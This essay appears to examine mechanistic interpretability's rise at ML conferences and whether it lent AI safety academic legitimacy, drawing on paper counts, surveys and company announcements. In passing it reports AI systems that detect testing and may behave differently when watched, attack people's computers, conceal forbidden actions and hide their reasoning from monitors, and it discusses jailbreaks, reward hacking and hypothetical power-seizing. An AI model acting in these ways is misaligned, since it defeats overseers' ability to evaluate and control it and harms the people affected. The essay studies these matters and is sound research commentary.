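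Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, also published two posts in 2026 arguing that single neurons in language models are much easier to interpret than people had assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises the evidence. In a model that uses only some of its neurons for each token, removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations increased the loss by only 2.9 per cent, and most neurons seemed to have one main function. If these findings hold up, they weaken one of the main reasons for training sparse autoencoders, which is that neurons have too many meanings. But testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the findings apply to those companies' models, because the designs are secret.

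A lack of peer review doesn't seem to deter companies. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who had sorted the curve photographs for Distill in 2020.

Conference papers continue to build on company posts. Sutter and colleagues compare three theories of how networks store information. They attribute one to a 2023 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, and cite a note by Anthropic's Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn as evidence against another. A personal list of NeurIPS 2025 papers, mistitled *NeurIPS 2026 Interpretability Papers*, includes a proof about induction heads, which Anthropic had described several years earlier. Referees can check what an author does with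 an idea from a company's website, but they usually have to take the original experiments on trust, particularly if those involve a private model.

Researchers outside the companies often post their work before submitting it to a conference. Rigg marked about a dozen of the first hundred entries on the ICLR list as reposts of work already in circulation. One was Kissane and colleagues' study of attention layers, which received review scores of 6, 6 and 3.

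### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the MI team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the past year. The team would instead choose problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and measure its progress on test tasks that stand in for those problems, and it was willing to use methods from outside MI. It had already posted disappointing results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks.

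In a talk about the change, Nanda gave an example from Anthropic. Its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 could often detect when researchers were testing it, so its good behaviour in tests might not have carried over to real use. The researchers suppressed the internal signals connected with detecting tests and checked whether the model behaved worse, which they could do without a full account of how it worked.

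The argument for the ambitious approach is that a test task can only represent a problem someone has already thought of. When Elhage and colleagues introduced their framework for Transformers in 2021, they hoped that reverse-engineering might reveal safety problems in models that nobody had built yet. A steering experiment that targets a model's suspicion that it is being tested is useful only once people know to worry about that suspicion. The pragmatists can answer that a complete explanation is no help if it comes after the dangerous model has been built. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon such models will appear and how fast reverse-engineering is improving. Goodfire's results give the ambitious side some encouragement about the pace of reverse-engineering, but they are very recent.

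Anthropic had been the organisation best known for the ambitious approach. Its interpretability team had spent years trying to break networks into understandable parts and describe how those parts work together. On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that this team had also changed its priorities and now favoured research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

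Lindsey gave several reasons. Models were getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, so their written reasoning might no longer reveal what they were doing. Anthropic had found this in Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI had reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. AI systems had also attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do, and someone had to investigate why. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but Anthropic already used tools that translate a model's internal activity into text as part of its monitoring. The team didn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

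Both teams had good reason to want full reverse-engineering to work, so their two announcements are strong evidence that it had progressed more slowly than its supporters hoped, though not that it is impossible. Anthropic's team kept doing some basic research on how models think and generalise, so it had not become purely a monitoring group.

### Would academics carry on alone?

In 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe expected academic work to continue even if the AI safety community turned away from mechanistic interpretability. The main-track growth of 2025 can't show whether they were right, because researchers submitted the 2025 papers before Nanda's team announced its change of direction.

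The growth of the MI workshop in 2026 is more relevant and supports them so far, though AI-written papers account for some of that growth. The announcement also gave people something new to argue about, and Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned a debate on it for the workshop.

But this has been a fairly mild test, because the safety teams changed their methods and kept working on interpretability, and Nanda and his colleagues explicitly invited academics to join them. If charities stopped paying for academic MI, or if new students chose another subject, some academics would probably move on too. Lindsey's post is two days old as of 5 December 2026, too recent to have affected any conference.

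Paper counts may not clearly show what happens next. Nanda's team says that its broader programme includes much work that isn't MI. If academics follow its example, they may keep studying the insides of models but stop using the word "mechanistic". Keyword-based counts would then fall even though the research had continued.

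## Whether the acceptance gave AI safety academic legitimacy

When Neel Nanda called the first ICML workshop a "lagging indicator" of legitimacy, he meant the legitimacy of MI itself. The further claim that MI's acceptance made AI safety respectable too implies that AI safety would have less academic standing today if ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had never accepted MI. Showing that both gained standing at about the same time isn't enough to establish this, because something else, such as the arrival of ChatGPT, could have helped both.

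AI safety started with little academic legitimacy. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. By late 2025 she called safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Both are well placed to notice such a change, but their impressions don't show what caused it.

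### How mechanistic interpretability could have helped

The simplest argument is that MI gave people a respectable way into AI safety research. A doctoral student could reverse-engineer a network that adds numbers and publish the result at ICLR without persuading a supervisor that AI might kill everyone. A reading group's announcement attributed MI's popularity within AI safety partly to its being tractable, easy to teach and publishable "in regular scientific venues".

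Many safety researchers didn't try to publish at mainstream machine learning conferences. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons people outside universities gave him: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write a machine learning paper, and they were too busy. Mechanistic interpretability researchers were therefore among the safety researchers a professor was most likely to come across at a conference.

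MI was popular among newcomers to AI safety. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Segerie, 2023) reported that 14 of the 16 final projects in June 2023 at ARENA, an AI safety training programme, were about interpretability. Interpretability hackathons run by the safety organisation Apart Research drew about three times as many people as its other hackathons. But these people had already chosen an AI safety event, so the figures show which part of safety they preferred, not whether MI had attracted them to the field.

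One of ARENA's organisers offered slightly better evidence in a reply to Segerie's post. After the course, some participants thought more highly of MI and some less, but their opinions of technical safety research as a whole had improved more consistently. Trying MI may have helped, but spending weeks among people who cared about safety might have had the same effect whatever they worked on.

MI might also have changed the minds of people who never worked on it. In 2022, Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* collected 19 arguments for how interpretability could reduce the risk of catastrophe. Academic legitimacy isn't one of them, but a few are closely related to it. If researchers found a feared problem inside a real model, he wrote, it would be easier to convince sceptics and get more people to work on the problem. He also listed two "cultural shifts": machine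 learning researchers who understood their models better might understand how they fail, and researchers who came to expect that understanding might notice how little they had.

Nanda illustrated the second shift with an analogy from Chris Olah. Someone who has only seen bridges built by piling up wood may not worry about a bigger bridge. Once they have seen a proper structural analysis, they will notice when a bridge doesn't have one.

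A small discussion group rated the 19 arguments and ranked the two cultural-shift arguments 14th and 16th. Nanda warned against taking these quick ratings seriously, but they suggest that winning over the rest of machine learning wasn't the main reason people did the work. Any improvement MI made to the standing of AI safety was probably mostly a side effect.

Another person who replied to Segerie argued that many outsiders dismiss warnings about AI because they don't believe that language models reason, and that induction heads are some evidence that they do. Segerie thought the Othello model was useful for outreach to such people. These findings could plausibly have been persuasive, but a professor can accept that a small network keeps track of an Othello game and still think it absurd to worry about losing control of a larger one.

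### Segerie's objections

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught interpretability to newcomers, thought outreach was the best argument for it. He found the other arguments much less convincing, because he thought that whatever people wanted to achieve with interpretability, they could probably achieve better by other means.

Segerie's main example was deception. Many people hoped that MI would reveal whether a model was secretly planning to act against its developers, but he argued that there may be no plan to find. A factory cleaning robot that has never been in a jungle has no plan for what to do there. Likewise, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may not be thinking about it, but might still seize power if the chance came. He also doubted that researchers could list all of a model's features and look for the dangerous ones, since a feature that detects guns may only mean that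 the model can recognise a gun.

If Segerie was right, mechanistic interpretability could improve the reputation of AI safety while doing little to make AI safer. He called it a "honeypot" for junior researchers, most of whom he thought would do more good elsewhere. He also feared that some safety research mainly served to make the big AI companies' other work look acceptable. He quoted a complaint from another forum post that many people in the field were really trying to "make AI Alignment seem legit". On this view, academic legitimacy can do harm, because people who want it will choose work that looks respectable over work that helps.

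Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected that nobody can predict the uses of new science in this way, and asked readers to imagine Galileo trying to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. But he agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability. Segerie later became more optimistic about the research, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and steering methods, but he stood by his earlier view of priorities.

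Segerie's criticisms mostly concern whether MI reduces risk, so even if they are right, acceptance could have given AI safety academic legitimacy. A more direct objection is that conferences can accept MI as science while ignoring the concern for AI safety that, according to Bereska and Gavves, helps distinguish it.

MI could also give AI safety only as much standing as it had itself, and some people in the field doubt that interpretability is worthwhile at all. Christopher Potts, who helped develop causal tests of language models, replies to them in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Some of these skeptics see AI as engineering, where results count for more than understanding. Potts answers that even someone who would rather just improve the models should hope that somebody else is trying to understand them.

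### What the growth in safety papers includes

Safety papers have become much more common at the main conferences. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) examined 69,290 main-track papers from four conferences in machine learning, three in language research and three on ethics and society.

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
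| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

A DeepSeek language model sorted the papers by title and abstract into safety, ethics, reliability and everything else. A second DeepSeek model then rechecked the safety and ethics papers and dropped those where the subject was only a side note, which left 2,182 safety papers. Silva and Oduro repeated the work on samples with a Google model. Its decisions matched the original ones 98 per cent of the time on which papers to keep at the first stage. The match was 85 per cent on side notes, though a human check of 34 disagreements supported the original label in 29. The exact totals are uncertain, but mistakes of this size couldn't produce a 38-fold increase.

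The definition of safety is a bigger problem. Silva and Oduro define it as research on "aligning, interpreting, or securing" highly capable systems, and they include interpretability research that gives general insight into how models work, even in toy models. Nanda's study of modular addition would probably count as a safety paper under this definition even if he had never mentioned risk. Anyone who used the total to show that MI's acceptance had helped AI safety would be counting many of the same papers as both cause and effect.

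Interpretability is in fact the largest subject in their safety category, with 761 of the 2,182 papers. It also includes a good deal of work that isn't MI, such as probing studies by language researchers. Together with 18 papers on monitoring, interpretability made up 55.9 per cent of safety papers in 2020 and 32.5 per cent in 2025. Applying these shares to the totals gives approximate numbers of papers:

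| | 2020 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and monitoring | 19 | 417 | 398 |
| Other safety research | 15 | 865 | 850 |
| All safety research | 34 | 1,282 | 1,248 |

Interpretability in this wide sense therefore accounts for about a third of the growth. Without it, safety's share of accepted papers still rises from 0.2 to 4.3 per cent.

### Too few MI papers to explain the rise

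A count of MI alone makes its direct share look smaller still. Safety papers rose by 420 between 2023 and 2024. Even if all 27 MI papers that Khanbayov and Kurban found for 2024 had counted as safety and there had been none the year before, they would make up only

27 / 420 = 6.4%

of that rise. Between 2024 and 2025, MI grew by 73 papers and safety by 702, so MI could account for at most about 10 per cent.

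These percentages are rough, because the two counts cover different conferences and label papers differently. But even if all of the roughly 117 MI papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues counted for 2023 and 2024 had appeared in 2024, MI would account for only 28 per cent of that year's rise in safety papers.

The timing doesn't suggest that the workshops caused the rise either. Safety's share of papers rose fastest between 2023 and 2024, but researchers had submitted nearly all of the 2024 papers before the first ICML workshop on MI that July. Earlier MI work, such as the grokking paper and the study of the Mary and John sentences, both published at ICLR in 2023, could still have influenced those papers.

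MI papers did not account for most of the growth, but they may still have persuaded researchers to take AI safety seriously. The paper counts can't establish whether they did. If twenty professors had read about induction heads, decided that AI safety was a serious subject and taken on students who worked on other safety topics, the counts would include a few MI papers and many other safety papers. The actual counts fit that description, but they would also fit it if those professors had never heard of induction heads.

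One way to tell these apart is to look at the subjects closest to the original worry, losing control of AI. If MI had made that worry respectable, research on it should have followed MI into the main tracks, but little had by 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, Silva and Oduro classed 14 as mainly about scheming and deception, 11 as tests for dangerous capabilities, 2 as control (keeping AI systems safe even if they are trying to cause harm) and 1 as biological risk. Together, these 28 papers made up 1.3 per cent of the safety papers over six years.

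This is evidence against the claim that MI's respectability spread to the rest of AI safety, but it isn't decisive. The classifier gave each paper only one main subject, so it may have counted some work on deception as interpretability or red-teaming. Some of these subjects were also very new, and the people working on them often published elsewhere.

### ChatGPT, public warnings and older safety research

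Most of the growth came from research on attacking chatbots and controlling their behaviour. Silva and Oduro found 422 papers on red-teaming, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave, for example with "jailbreak" prompts that get around its restrictions. Another 398 were on alignment training, which includes training a model on people's preferences between its answers. The three groups covering these and related subjects, such as safeguards, grew from 18 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 60 per cent in 2025. By the same arithmetic as before, they went from about 6 papers to about 770, which accounts for roughly 60 per cent of the total growth.

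OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 explains this pattern better than MI does. Many people were now using a product that anyone could try to jailbreak, and companies wanted to know how to prevent jailbreaks. Researchers could measure success by how often an attack worked, and they didn't need an opinion about superintelligence to study how to stop a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb. Silva and Oduro also connect the change to the spread of chat models.

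In May 2023, many well-known AI scientists also signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in machine learning, argued that year that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. Their opinion probably carried more weight in computer science departments than a conference paper on interpretability did.

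The warnings and ChatGPT came within months of each other, so dates alone can't separate their effects. The warnings may have had more effect on what people felt able to say, but ChatGPT seems to have had more effect on what they published, since the growth was in papers on jailbreaks and training rather than loss of control.

AI safety also had an older route into academic publishing. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with turning philosophical worries into a technical agenda. Its five problems included reward hacking (a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted) and safe exploration (how a system can learn by trial and error without causing damage), but not interpretability. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote the paper, so some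 of the people who later helped MI gain acceptance at conferences had already tried to present safety as ordinary machine learning.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 safety papers found by November 2023, most of them peer-reviewed. The number published each year had been growing since 2016. Much of this work concerned safe reinforcement learning and robustness, meaning how well a model handles noise, unusual inputs or deliberate attacks. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see AI safety research as a continuation of the safety engineering used for aircraft and medicines.

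Whether MI's acceptance gave AI safety academic legitimacy therefore depends on what "AI safety" means. If it includes making a classifier robust to bad data, it was a proper academic subject before MI reached the main conferences, so it didn't owe its legitimacy to MI. If it means preventing a catastrophe, MI's acceptance could have helped more, but there is much less evidence that the subject has become respectable. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh think that defining safety by existential risk puts off researchers who would otherwise contribute. If they are right, MI's close association with existential risk could even have made some academics more reluctant to contribute.

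### What AI researchers say they worry about

Surveys measure attitudes more directly than paper counts do. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from the summer of 2024 of 4,260 people who had recently posted AI papers online, about three-quarters of them at universities or research organisations. It asked what one thing worried them most about AI. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6 per cent. Alignment and control made up 4.0 per cent of answers, and models being black boxes, a category that included interpretability, made up 3.8 per cent. Only 3 per cent were about existential risk.

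O'Donovan and colleagues take this as a corrective to the attention existential risk gets in the media and policy. It is weaker evidence about legitimacy, because they asked respondents for only one worry. Somebody who puts the chance of human extinction at 5 per cent may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. A person can also regard a subject as proper research without worrying much about it.

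In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts, most of them academics. 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 per cent thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. But 43 per cent thought people generally overstated catastrophic risks, so at least a fifth of the sample must have thought the risks were both overstated and worth researchers' concern.

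Many of them knew little about AI safety. Field asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Among the academics, 70 per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name. This suggests that AI safety could win general approval without many people reading its literature. However, the sample was small, only a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and about 9 per cent of the respondents were safety researchers, most of whom Field had reached through an AI safety fellowship.

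In a larger survey in 2023, AI Impacts had asked researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Roughly 40 per cent of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 per cent, according to Field. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions treat researchers as forecasters and leave no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reports a concern that money AI Impacts had received from backers of effective altruism might have influenced the survey's framing. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that researchers' views on existential risk are important enough to ask about in at least one survey.

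The results are fairly easy to reconcile. Few people choose extinction when asked to name one worry, but many give it a probability that isn't tiny when asked to estimate one. None of these surveys included a question about whether MI had affected anyone's opinion. It would be better to ask professors when they first took AI safety seriously and what changed their minds, preferably before mentioning interpretability.

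### Students, grants and academic posts

Student demand is probably the best evidence that AI safety has become more accepted in universities. "Academia is not hurting for students," Saphra said. MATS, which trains people in MI and several other kinds of safety research, received about 20 times as many applications as it had three years earlier, according to Transformer.

But this demand may have caused MI's acceptance as much as resulted from it. If Saphra and Wiegreffe are right that professors took up MI partly because students wanted it, interest in AI safety may have drawn students to MI, and they and their supervisors may then have brought it to the conferences. Published papers could also have attracted more students, and application figures can't show which effect was larger.

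Grants are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Coefficient Giving, the charity formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups concerned with advanced AI, including universities. It was already convinced that the risks were serious, so its grants show that academics were willing to take the money, not that their colleagues respected the subject. Grants from ordinary public science agencies would be better evidence, but Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, says that US federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research.

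Britain may be different. A reader commented under the Transformer article that the government's AI Security Institute offered academics £15 million in grants and could fund only half of the projects it wanted to. The same reader says that most MATS scholars publish at a main conference, and that those who don't are often doing work that academics find uninteresting. This would fit the idea that conferences accept MI and similar subjects but not others, though it's only one person's comment.

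Academic posts would be a stronger sign than either, because a university that hires a professor commits itself for decades. There doesn't seem to be a public count of posts in AI safety or MI, and one would be difficult to make. Saphra, for example, was about to become a professor at Boston University. Her appointment could count as a success for interpretability, but it would be odd to count it as one for AI safety, since she has criticised the safety community.

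### Why some researchers see a loss

Researchers in AI ethics study harms such as discrimination and surveillance, usually in systems that people already use. Some of them don't want AI safety to have more academic standing, at least in its present form. They argue that attention to a possible future catastrophe takes money and talent away from helping people whom AI is harming now.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller mapped the co-authorships in 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one community. Chains of five or fewer co-authorships linked 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random.

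The divide is real, but some of the figures exaggerate it. Roytburg and Miller stress that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the two groups. With shuffled labels the figure was still 53 per cent, so most of this concentration comes from the network's general shape. About half of the authors had used terms from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also defined safety very broadly. When Silva and Oduro checked a large set of the same papers, they put only 27 per cent of those labelled "safety" in their own safety category.

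The study can't show whether MI brought the communities closer, because it doesn't track MI separately. Roytburg and Miller think it could, and they suggest using MI methods to audit AI systems for the harms that ethics researchers study. That would give ethics researchers a reason to value MI whatever they thought about existential risk.

Silva and Oduro make the strongest case that the rise of AI safety is a loss. They draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats well-off white men as if they stood for all of humanity. They think AI safety researchers repeat this mistake when they decide what counts as a catastrophe. Most of the safety frameworks that AI companies publish include rules for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or might escape control. Few include a similar rule for models that discriminate against Black people in housing or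 jobs.

Silva and Oduro found the same gap in the research. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Harm to people or social groups was mentioned in 78 per cent of ethics papers, 11 per cent of safety papers and 2 per cent of interpretability papers. They did not count a mention of catastrophic risk alone, so the interpretability figure doesn't mean that those researchers ignored danger. It does show that few interpretability abstracts describe the research as being about particular people or groups.

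They acknowledge that part of the gap follows from their definitions, because they normally classed work on social bias as ethics, so they also looked at the words each abstract used. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only 3 described the harm as a matter of safety. Some of the others had found harm caused by safety measures themselves, such as toxic-language filters that work badly for speakers of African American English.

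Safety overtook ethics by growing faster at the same conferences, but there is no sign in these figures that it pushed ethics papers out. Ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and kept roughly the same share of a much larger total. Silva and Oduro mainly describe ethics research losing influence over which harms governments and companies test for. If MI helped make AI safety respectable, they would have reason to count that against MI. But one of the two safety papers they found with a substantial focus on race was an interpretability study, published at NeurIPS in 2024, which used its method to analyse bias in image generators.
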